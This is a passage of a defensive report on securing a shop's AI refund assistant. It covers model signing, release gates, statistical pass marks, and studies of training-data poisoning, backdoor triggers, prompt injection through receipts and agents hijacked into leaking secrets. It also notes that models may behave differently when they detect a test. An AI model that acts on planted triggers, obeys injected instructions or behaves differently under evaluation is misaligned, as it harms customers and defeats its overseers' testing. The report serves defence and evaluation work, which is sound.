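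A safe format for the weights does not make the other files in a model download safe. Models usually come with a configuration file, and the software that reads it can have flaws. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-5241* describes one in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. Users could set an option to refuse any code supplied with a model, but for one type of model the library took the setting from the model's own configuration file instead, so an attacker could switch the protection off from inside the download. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) lists cloud credentials and access tokens among the things a bypass of this option could expose. Unit 42, a security research group, found three other open-source libraries that could run code while loading a model's settings. The shop should therefore open a new model for the first time on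 an isolated machine with no passwords on it and no internet connection.

### Detecting a substituted model

An attacker could replace the receipt reader with a model that passes a scan for suspicious imports but misreads certain totals. Model signing detects this kind of substitution. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format that works with models of any size.

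The developer computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights and configuration, and lists the hashes. A signing program then uses the developer's private key, a secret number, to produce a signature for the list. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key could have made it. After downloading the model, the shop computes the hashes again, compares them with the list, and verifies the signature.

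If an attacker changes one weight, that file's hash no longer matches the signed list. If he updates the list to match, the signature is no longer valid. But he could sign the new list with his own key, and a pipeline that accepts any valid signature would accept his, so the company also has to specify whose signature it expects. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user runs the whole check with a single command that includes the expected signer's identity.

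When Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software, it recommended verifying a model whenever somebody uploads it to a shared store, a team selects it for a product, or another training run uses it. For the shop, this means checking the receipt reader when it arrives and again before each deployment, in case an intruder has replaced the stored copy. Google's argument holds only if nobody has compromised the system where the developer trained the model. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign a poisoned model. Google (2023) proposed pairing signatures with SLSA, a specification under which the build system also issues a signed record of how it made the file and from what inputs.

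These checks don't apply to the rented language model, but the shop can still record which model it asked for in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product. The entry for the receipt reader would include its version, source, licence, hash and signer, and whatever its developer has disclosed about the training data. The entry for the rented model would include the supplier, the exact model name and the settings the shop sends with each request.

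The bill of materials is most useful when somebody announces a new flaw. After the disclosure about Transformers, a team with an up-to-date list could search for the affected versions and know within minutes which products to fix. The pipeline should generate the list at every build, because one maintained by hand soon falls behind. Even then, the list can include only what suppliers disclose.

### Build: fixed parts and short-lived keys

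Most software depends on packages other people wrote. Pinning a dependency means naming its exact version, and preferably its hash, in a lock file stored with the code. NVIDIA recommends this even for the tool that verifies model signatures. Python's package installer can refuse any download whose hash differs from the expected one, which protects against tampering and against typosquatting, where an attacker publishes a harmful package under a name that is easy to mistype. But a team that pinned a vulnerable version of Transformers in May would still have it in December unless someone updated the lock file. The pipeline should therefore propose updates on a schedule and run each one through the same tests as any other change.

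The pipeline needs credentials to publish a new version, and an attacker who obtained them could publish one too. Teams used to store a password or key that stayed valid for months. A safer pipeline requests a token from an identity service when a job starts. The token identifies the job, grants only the permissions the job needs, and expires soon afterwards. The signing tools Google recommends use such identity tokens, so developers have no long-lived key to protect or replace. An expired token found in a log file is useless to a thief, but an attacker who controls a running job can use its token until it expires.

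For this reason, a job that reads text from strangers should hold no valuable credentials. Many teams now let AI agents read bug reports and propose fixes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that outside documentation or code could hijack such an agent and make it leak secrets through the changes it submits. The shop can run the agent that reads reports in one job and publish releases from another, with an engineer's approval in between.

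The same separation applies inside the assistant. The refund function holds the key to the payment system, so the model cannot reveal it. Models also give more weight to a developer's messages than to a user's, so OpenAI's safety page advises developers never to paste untrusted text into their own messages. If the shop inserted the customer's name into its standing instructions, a customer could register an instruction as their name, and the model might treat it as the developer's.

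The team can also delete text once the assistant is finished with it. After the assistant turns a customer's question into a database search, the software can remove her message and give the model only the search and its results to write up. An instruction in the message then cannot affect the wording of the reply. The reply may be less helpful, since the model no longer has the other details in her message, such as a question about a gift receipt.

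### Tests on every change and before every release

The shop writes 60 short test conversations and runs them whenever someone changes the code, the prompt, a policy page or the model's settings. One customer asks for a refund on day 30 and another on day 31. A third uploads a receipt with a hidden instruction, and a fourth asks about her neighbour's order. A fifth mixes a sensible question about refunds with an improper request. The shop includes this test because a filter that makes one decision per message may let the whole message through. The tests use invented customers and a fake payment system.

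Many of these tests can check the assistant's actions rather than its exact words, such as whether it called the refund function, for which order and for how much. OpenAI's safety page recommends trace grading, which scores the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. This would catch an assistant that refused to discuss the neighbour's order after looking it up. For answers in prose, the test program can search for a fact such as "30 days", or ask another model to grade the reply. Graders make mistakes, so somebody has to read a sample of their decisions.

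Before a release, the shop runs a longer set of 3,000 conversations, many with several turns. This set should contain questions the engineers have not seen. Otherwise they may adjust the prompt until it passes the known tests without improving anything else. The shop also holds red-teaming sessions before a release, in which people or programs try to make the assistant fail. When an attack succeeds, the team adds it to the tests that run on every change.

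The pipeline then combines the results in a gate. A simple version might look like this:

```
function release_gate(build):
    problems = []

    # Exact checks: one failure blocks the release
    for document in build.documents:
        if hash(document) != approved_hash[document.id]:
            add "unapproved text in " + document.id to problems
    for model in build.downloaded_models:
        if not signature_is_valid(model, expected_signer[model.name]):
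            add "cannot verify " + model.name to problems
    if build.permissions != threat_model.permissions:
        add "permissions differ from the threat model" to problems

    # Scored checks: answers vary, so run each test five times
    for suite in [refund_policy, hidden_instructions, privacy]:
        results = run(suite, build, repeats = 5)
        if results.pass_rate < threshold[suite]:
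            add suite.name + " is below its threshold" to problems
        if results.forbidden_payments > 0:
            add "forbidden payment in " + suite.name to problems

    save_report(build.id, problems)
    if problems is empty:
        return "release to 5% of customers"
    return "block"
```

The gate checks payments separately from the pass rate because a single forbidden payment suggests a fault in the refund function, which should enforce its rules however the model behaves. One such payment would barely change a pass rate averaged over hundreds of conversations. If a check crashes or takes too long, the pipeline should count that as a failure. Otherwise an attacker or a tired engineer could get a release through by breaking the check.

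### Release: a small share of customers first

A version that passes the gate goes out as a canary release to 5% of customers. Besides error counts and response times, the team compares the share of conversations that end in a refund, the average refund amount, and how often customers ask for a human.

A small release reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. With 2,000 conversations a day, the new version handles about 100. If a fault affects one conversation in 200, there is about a 61% chance (0.995^100) that none of those 100 shows it. The shop would need roughly 600 conversations, or six days, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Teams that want to move faster can run the new version on copies of real conversations without sending its replies or paying its refunds, but they can't observe how customers would have responded.

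Rolling back means returning to a combination that the team knows worked. That combination includes the assistant's code, prompt, model names and settings, document index and refund limits, so the pipeline should save them together under one version number. If an engineer restores last week's prompt but leaves this week's documents in place, the assistant will run on a combination that nobody has tested.

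A rollback can't recover money the assistant has already paid out, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old model. The shop therefore also needs a switch that turns off the refund tool and sends every refund request to staff, while the assistant continues to answer questions. Engineers should test the switch before they need it.

### Operation: logs, guardrails and changes by the supplier

For each conversation, the shop logs the version number, the documents retrieved, the functions called, and the name of any employee who approved a refund. Sotiropoulos recommends write-once storage, which prevents an intruder from erasing the evidence. The logs also contain personal data, so the shop needs to restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

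Guardrails are rules or filters that limit what a running system may receive, output or do. OpenAI's guide recommends several layers, including a filter for off-topic questions, another for attempts to override the assistant's instructions, a check for personal data in replies, and simple rules such as a maximum message length. By default, OpenAI's software runs these filters alongside the main model to save time. That is fine for a reply the shop can still withhold, but a refund could go through before the filter finishes. The refund function should wait for the result, and the guide suggests pausing for checks before high-risk actions.

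Filters also miss attacks. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that a small filtering model fails to decode but the larger main model solves. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more but would make every request slower and more expensive. The article compares guardrails to a safety net, and the shop should treat its filters much like one, as a backup to the refund limits, which still apply when a filter fails.

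A drift alert warns the team when the assistant's behaviour moves away from its usual pattern. Suppose 8% of conversations normally end in a refund. With n = 2,000 conversations a day and p = 0.08, chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), or about 0.6 percentage points. An alert set at three standard deviations would go off above 9.8% or below 6.2%. If only chance affected the rate, this would cause about one false alarm a year. But January returns would set it off every winter, so the shop should compare each day with the same season in earlier years. The alert can also miss fraud kept to a low daily volume, since twenty extra fraudulent refunds a day would raise the rate only to 9%.

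To catch changes that the supplier makes to the rented model, the shop can run its 60 test conversations every morning, even when its own staff have changed nothing, and have a script check the supplier's change log. Where the supplier discloses token probabilities, the shop can also send the one-letter requests that Chauvin and colleagues used, which cost little. If the supplier announces a new version or the morning's scores fall, the pipeline should treat the model as a new release and run the full set. It can switch off the refund tool until the results are in.

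### Overrides and the work that people still do

Every gate will sometimes block a harmless change, and teams will find ways to bypass it if they have no official override. Each override should apply to one build, include a reason and expire on a set date. The engineer who wrote the change should not approve the override. Zhang and colleagues describe eight roles for securing machine-learning systems, from business stakeholder to dedicated security engineer. A small company will have to combine several of these roles and might divide the work as follows.

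| Stage | Who may override a check | Record | Work that stays manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Product owner, after a security review | Dated threat model and list of permissions | Imagining attacks; deciding what loss is tolerable |
| Data | Owner of the document | Source, hash and approver of each version | Checking that the policy is correct |
| Outside models | Security lead, for one named file | Scan and signature results; bill of materials | Judging the supplier; examining flagged code |
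| Build | A second engineer, until a set date | Lock file; log of tokens issued | Deciding which updates are urgent |
| Test | Product owner for a narrow miss; nobody for a forbidden payment | Scores and transcripts for that build | Inventing new attacks; checking the grader |
| Release | Nobody may skip the 5% stage; the engineer on call may roll back at any time | Versions, shares of traffic and times | Deciding whether an odd result matters |
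| Operation | Support staff may approve a held refund; the engineer on call may switch off the tool | Write-once logs; alerts and responses | Investigating alerts; approving large refunds |

Software can draft a list of threats or generate thousands of attacks, but a person has to decide how much money the shop is willing to lose and answer for that decision. Sotiropoulos bases the frequency of reviews on risk, from continuous for the most dangerous systems to once a year for the safest.

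### Time and money

Published guidance tends to describe these checks without saying what they cost, so a team has to make its own estimate. This illustration assumes that each test conversation uses 4,000 tokens and takes ten seconds, that 20 run at a time, and that the supplier charges 3 euros per million tokens. Prices vary widely between models.

| Item | Amount | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
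| Tests on every change | 60 conversations, five times each | 2.5 minutes | 3.60 euros per run |
| Tests before a release | 3,000 conversations, five times each | About 2 hours | 180 euros per run |
| A guardrail as large as the main model | 2,000 conversations a day | Some delay to each reply | About 24 euros a day |
| Approval of refunds over 50 euros | 40 refunds a day at 3 minutes each | 2 hours of staff time | 60 euros a day at 30 euros an hour |

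On these assumptions, the quick tests fit within the ten minutes that programmers usually allow for a first check, and testing five changes a day would cost 18 euros. The approval queue costs more than three times as much. Signature checks and hashes use no tokens and little computing time. The table leaves out the engineers' time for writing the threat model, the tests and the refund function, which could easily cost more than everything in the table during the first year.

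The estimate depends heavily on the refund limit. At 8% of 2,000 conversations, the assistant handles 160 refunds a day, and the table is based on the assumption that a quarter of them exceed 50 euros. If the shop sent every refund to an employee, reviewing them would take eight hours a day.

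## Setting a pass mark when a model's answers vary

Someone has to choose the pass-rate thresholds for the shop's release gate. In its quick tests, the shop runs 60 conversations five times each, which gives 300 results. Even if a new version of the assistant gets all 300 right, it may still fail some customers, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often.

### What a clean run rules out

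Assume for now that the 300 results are independent trials, like tosses of one coin. If the assistant fails each trial with probability p, it passes one with probability 1 − p and all 300 with probability (1 − p)^300. With p = 2%, a clean run would happen only 0.2% of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. With p = 0.5%, it would happen 22% of the time, so that rate remains plausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

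- (1 − p)^300 = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three approximates it by dividing 3 by the number of trials. 300 clean results can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 20 mistakes a day at 2,000 conversations a day.

Ruling out rarer failures takes more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean trials, while ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995. Allowing a failure also increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automatic controllers, reports that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails and 77 if one does. For the shop's 1% limit at 95% confidence, the numbers are 299 and 473.

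Suppose the gate is 100 trials with no failures allowed, and a faulty version fails 2% of trials. That version will pass the gate about 13% of the time (0.98^100 = 0.133). Rerunning a failed gate until it passes raises that chance, to 35% with three attempts.

Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, set a gate like this for robot skills written by a language model. To pass, a skill needed at least 95 successes in 100 trials and no safety aborts. On the hardest task, every attempt had 78 to 95 successes but also 3 to 16 aborts, so none passed. Even with no aborts in 100 trials, the true abort rate could still have been as high as 3.6%, by their slightly stricter method of calculation.

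People are also tempted to rely on much smaller samples. For example, after staff approve ten large refunds in a row, a manager might propose letting the assistant pay such refunds without approval. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean approvals are consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%. It adds that if the reviewer was rejecting the bad cases, the clean record is evidence about the reviewer rather than the assistant. The shop should therefore count every refund the assistant proposed, including the rejected ones.

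### Telling a worse version from bad luck

Most releases replace a version that already works tolerably well. If the old assistant fails 2% of the time, the shop would like to notice when the new one fails 4% of the time. It has to accept two risks. Here it tolerates a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power). The calculation has four steps:

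1. A trial that fails with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for the old version and 0.0384 for the new one.
2. With n trials of each version, the difference between their failure rates has a standard error of √((0.0196 + 0.0384)/n), or √(0.058/n).
3. To keep false alarms at 5%, the alarm should sound only when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real rise to cross that line 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
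4. Setting 0.02 = 2.80 × √(0.058/n) gives n = 2.80² × 0.058 / 0.02², or about 1,140 trials per version.

The quick tests have far too few trials for this, as public test sets often do. Kaur finds that detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model, and that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, would detect it only 22.6% of the time.

Big faults are much easier to find than subtle ones. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a pipeline that compares each candidate with the latest accepted version. When the researchers deliberately damaged a prompt's policy instructions, the policy score fell by 93 percentage points on one set of support tickets and 97 on another, and the gate blocked the change both times. A few dozen conversations are enough to detect a fault that large, so it is worth running the quick tests on every change even though they miss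 subtler faults.

A team can also get more precise results from the same number of trials by giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this because some questions are hard for any model. In an example where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the method cuts the variance by a third. A similar reduction would bring the shop's 1,140 conversations down to about 760. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature just to make its scores steadier, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

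An overall average can hide a fault that affects one type of customer, while a single changed answer may be noise. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to judge new versions by groups of related cases instead. The shop might track gift returns and damaged goods separately, but to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in each group, it needs the full sample for each.

### When most alarms are false

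The shop may add more gates over time, such as for privacy, tone and speed. Suppose it has 20, each of which wrongly fails 5% of good builds, and their errors are independent. A good build then passes all 20 with probability 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. The pipeline therefore blocks 64% of good builds, and engineers soon learn to treat a failed check as a nuisance.

Allowing each gate only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm (5% divided by 20) brings the total back to about 5%, but it requires a larger sample. In the calculation above, 1.96 becomes 3.02, which raises the number of trials per version from 1,140 to about 2,170. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates sample-size calculations and Holm's procedure, a correction that requires somewhat fewer trials. It applies the correction to every comparison a team ran, including those the team might prefer not to report.

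Some false alarms come from the testing system. *ARIA* (2026) used a language-model agent to test a car's infotainment system and ran six of the tests five times each. Two of the six each gave the right result four times and a spurious error once, because the agent had run out of retries. A pipeline can reasonably rerun a test that ended without a verdict, provided it still blocks the release if the test never finishes. It should not rerun a test that returned a failure.

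Filters on live traffic have a different problem, because attacks are rare. Take a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests, and suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are attacks, and the filter catches 95 of them;
- 999,900 are normal, and the filter wrongly flags 9,999 of them;
- 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%.

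At the shop, that means one attack every five days and about 20 false alarms every day. Catching every attack would raise the share of correct alarms to only 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. The filter can still be useful, because a flagged request is 94 times as likely to be an attack as an average one. The shop could keep answering questions in a flagged conversation but hold any refund for a second check, so an honest customer would have only a short wait.

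### Why 300 results can be worth only 60

So far the trials have been independent, but the shop's 300 results come from only 60 conversations. If the assistant handles a neighbour's order correctly once, it will probably do so the other four times. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of results, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. With n = 300, m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the shop has the equivalent of 100 trials, and a run with no failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3% instead of 1%. With ρ = 1, it has the equivalent of 60 trials, and the limit is 4.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model where grouping matters.

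Scores can vary much more when test cases come from only a few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% error bars contained the true score only 51% of the time. A team that has a language model produce 50 rewordings of each test conversation also risks error bars that are too narrow.

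Repeated runs are still useful because they show how consistent the assistant is on each conversation. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Five repeats give the shop a more precise score on its 60 conversations, but it mainly needs to test more conversations to estimate how well the assistant will answer the questions customers ask next month.

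The usual formula for error bars also fails on small test sets. When every test passes, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero, whether for 10 tests or 10,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that these error bars are usually much too narrow for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions, and provide free software for calculating better ones.

### Attackers, rehearsed tests and unreliable graders

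A failure rate averages over the test conversations, but an attacker looks for the worst one. If a hidden instruction works once in 100 attempts on average, someone who sends 100 receipts has a 63% chance of at least one success and can then reuse the wording that worked.

Testers who adapt as attackers do give better evidence about real attacks, but their trials are harder to count. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. If five such campaigns by different experts all fail, the next one could still have up to a 45% chance of success by the method above. But a single campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it nearly always breaks a weak system and rarely breaks a strong one. To check whether it does, a team has to try the same campaign on a system it knows is weak, which few laboratories report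 doing.

Engineers can unintentionally make a test unreliable by trying many prompts on it and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose they try 20 wordings of the assistant's prompt, each of which would pass 90% of conversations in the long run, and the pass mark is 57 out of 60. Each wording has a 14% chance of reaching it by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 95%. Similar wordings tend to fail on the same conversations, so the real figure would be lower, but the best score would still overstate that wording's long-run pass rate.

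The usual remedy is a held-out set, like the unseen questions in the shop's pre-release tests. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance that the international network of public AI institutes completed in July, describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. Holding out a quarter of the shop's 60 quick tests would give 15 conversations, and even if the model passed them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 18%. Holding out a fifth of the 3,000 pre-release conversations would give 600, and passing all of those would lower that limit to 0.5%. A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use, so the shop should add fresh conversations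 after every few uses.

A language model that grades the answers introduces its own errors. Suppose the assistant fails 2% of the time, and the grader catches 80% of those failures but wrongly fails 3% of good answers. The recorded failure rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.54%, and about two-thirds of the recorded failures are the grader's mistakes. Running more trials would not correct this error. The shop can estimate the grader's two error rates by comparing a representative sample of its grades with human judgements, as NAAIMES recommends, and then correct the result: (4.54% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 2%.

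Models may also behave differently when something in a conversation suggests a test. The network's guidance asks evaluators to report when a model remarks that it is being tested, but warns that a model may respond to such cues without mentioning them. Measuring such unmentioned responses remains an open research problem. The shop can at least remove obvious cues, such as a customer named Test User, and compare test results with the model's behavior in the canary release.

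Realistic tests also help because public test prompts can differ from what users type. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Real attacks may look more like the test prompts, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends testing the whole product in its intended setting, with tests that reflect real user interactions. For the shop, that means including its own refund rules, order database and typical customer messages.

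### Guidance and tools

The network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automated grading. The network also recommends running several trials per question, calculating the sample size in advance, reporting results with error bars, and keeping full logs with the model version and settings. A product team could do all of this. But the guidance doesn't cover red teaming, designing new tests or interpreting results, so it doesn't help a team choose a pass mark.

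It also does not cover the problems specific to agents, such as the shop's assistant, though it says many of its practices apply to them. In its account of the network's joint tests of agents, the AI Security Institute quotes an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". After the July meeting, the institute said the network would give agents particular attention in its further guidance.

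For the machinery, teams can use free tools. The Institute released Inspect, its toolkit for building, running and scoring evaluations, in May 2024. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* announces a broader guide in five layers:

- **Evaluate:** repeatable tests that work across suppliers.
- **Isolate:** containment that matches the risk of each test.
- **Connect:** records and cost controls for calls to model suppliers.
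- **Run:** the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
- **Scale:** supercomputer capacity for the largest open models.

The shop could use the first three and ignore the last. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but the shop would still have to write its own for its refund policy.

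### Pass marks for the refund assistant

A single threshold suits few products, because the same assistant can make both harmless and serious mistakes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a tiered gate, in which test cases for safety and authority rules must pass on every repeated run, while ordinary cases must reach a set pass rate, such as 95%. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds an "inconclusive" outcome to pass and fail. Inconclusive results go to a person, much as narrow misses do in Maiorano's gate.

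A rule of zero failures suits forbidden payments, because the refund function should make them impossible. If the shop applied the same rule to the wording of replies, a version that phrased one answer in 1,000 badly would fail a 3,000-trial test 95% of the time.

The table shows one possible set of rules for the shop. The costs are for one run of each conversation, using the earlier assumption of 4,000 tokens per conversation at 3 euros per million tokens.

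| Check | Rule | What a pass supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden payments: 3,000 different conversations | Block on any failure | A rate below 0.1% on similar conversations, with 95% confidence | 36 euros |
| Policy answers: 1,140 conversations with each version | Block on a clear rise in failures; a person decides unclear cases | At least an 80% chance of having caught a rise from 2% to 4% | 27 euros |
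| Held-out conversations: 600 | Investigate if the score is clearly below that on the tuning set | Little sign that the team has tuned to its own tests | 7 euros |
| Red teaming: five separate campaigns | Fix every successful attack, then add it to the tests | These testers found no way through; no useful percentage | Testers' time |

A team that can't write 3,000 really different conversations should accept a weaker claim. If it tests 300 different conversations and sees no failures, it can still say the failure rate is probably below 1%.

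The test report should give the number of different conversations, runs per conversation and failures, along with the grading method. Published results often omit these details. Kaur found only one result across nine public documents from AI developers that gave exact counts of both harmful answers and trials. Even exact counts can be hard to compare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero success rates. It found that an OpenAI figure covered repeated attempts at one task, while a Google report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

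## Controlled experiments on individual checks

Small samples limit published research as much as they limit the shop's own tests. Researchers have tested several kinds of check on sets of known attacks and known harmless cases, so they could count misses and false alarms. Some sets contain a thousand files, but others contain only a few dozen tasks or a dozen models.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

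Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned documents to affect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

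At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adapts a finished model. The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked. A shop that trains a model on support tickets therefore can't rely on a large number of honest tickets to offset a fraudster's fake ones. *SilentCall* (2026), which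 fine-tuned agents, also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents misbehaved even without the trigger, which would make the problem easier to notice.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it persists after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate trial, further training on clean text slowly weakened another hidden behaviour. An attacker would also have to get the 250 documents through the developers' collection and filtering into the training set, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates would require altering between 100,000 and a million web pages.

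Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker had to plant in text the agent would read.

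A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from a single training run. A harmful action can therefore survive clean training, but these results do not justify applying the figure of 250 documents to agents.

Testing could miss this kind of poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for a clean model, and they almost never issued the command on ordinary requests. The shop could run all 3,000 of its pre-release conversations on such a model and see nothing wrong unless one of them contained the trigger. Filtering the training data would also be hard, because the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document was harder to filter out. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent can do, by isolating it,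 limiting its permissions or asking a person to confirm risky actions. The shop's refund limits are a control of this kind.

### Looking for a hidden trigger in the weights

A firm that holds a model's weights can search them for signs of poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without knowing the backdoor's trigger in advance. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strangely the model reacts to each.

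According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose trigger led to a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the method that gave the shop its 1% limit. Microsoft adds that the scanner has more difficulty with triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as insecure code, and that the company has not tried it on models that handle images as well as text. The scanner therefore may not suit the shop's receipt reader. It also can't examine the rented model, because the supplier keeps the weights.

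False-alarm rates can also depend on how developers trained the clean models in the test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detector that had seemed to raise no false alarms until its designers tried clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. It then wrongly flagged two of six clean models. A correction removed both errors without making the detector miss any poisoned models in that run, but the alarm threshold for one family of models was still based on a single clean example. A company that downloads models from many sources will get models trained in many different ways.

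An engineer may still need to investigate after a correct alarm. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detector on a model that repeats an insult whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The detector's top candidates for the trigger were similar phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the insult. With this result, an engineer would know where to look but would not have proof that the model was poisoned.

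### Scanners for model files

Checking a downloaded file for harmful code is a better-defined task, and the trials are larger. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious model files in the pickle format, which can run code when loaded. They compared three existing scanners with their own, also called DITTO. It traces what a file would do without running the risky steps, then has a language model judge whether the result looks like an attack.

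| Scanner | Files it could analyse | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The error rates count only the files that each scanner analysed. ModelScan classified seven malicious files as safe and failed to analyse more than a fifth of the collection, so a pipeline that used it would have to block any file without a result. DITTO's extra four seconds would hardly matter to an organisation that adopts a new model a few times a year.

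In Trail of Bits' own test, its scanner Fickling wrongly flagged only about 1% of safe files. Qin and colleagues used different files and reduced every scanner's output to either safe or malicious, so the two tests may have counted different levels of warning as an alarm. Hugging Face's site also had no scan result for many of the harmless files in Qin and colleagues' collection, which probably makes it harder than a typical set of downloads. A team choosing a scanner would learn more from running the candidates on the models it already uses than from either figure.

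DITTO's result also needs a second test by somebody else, because its designers built both the scanner and the test collection. It missed none of the 92 malicious files, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 3.2%. It raised only 20 false alarms across three runs. In seven of them, the language model described a file's behaviour as consistent with normal loading but still labelled the file malicious.

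For widely used models, false alarms may be the larger problem. Qin and colleagues found 21 files in popular Hugging Face repositories that the site's scan had marked unsafe, and classed all 21 as harmless. But *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that scanners on the same site missed harmful test files in formats they were not built to read, so a scan with no warning doesn't prove that a file is safe.

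A team can avoid much of this trouble by refusing pickle files. Only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 contained any. The other option is a restricted loader such as PyTorch's, but one such loader blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in an earlier experiment that Qin and colleagues cite.

### Prompt-injection defences and the tasks they break

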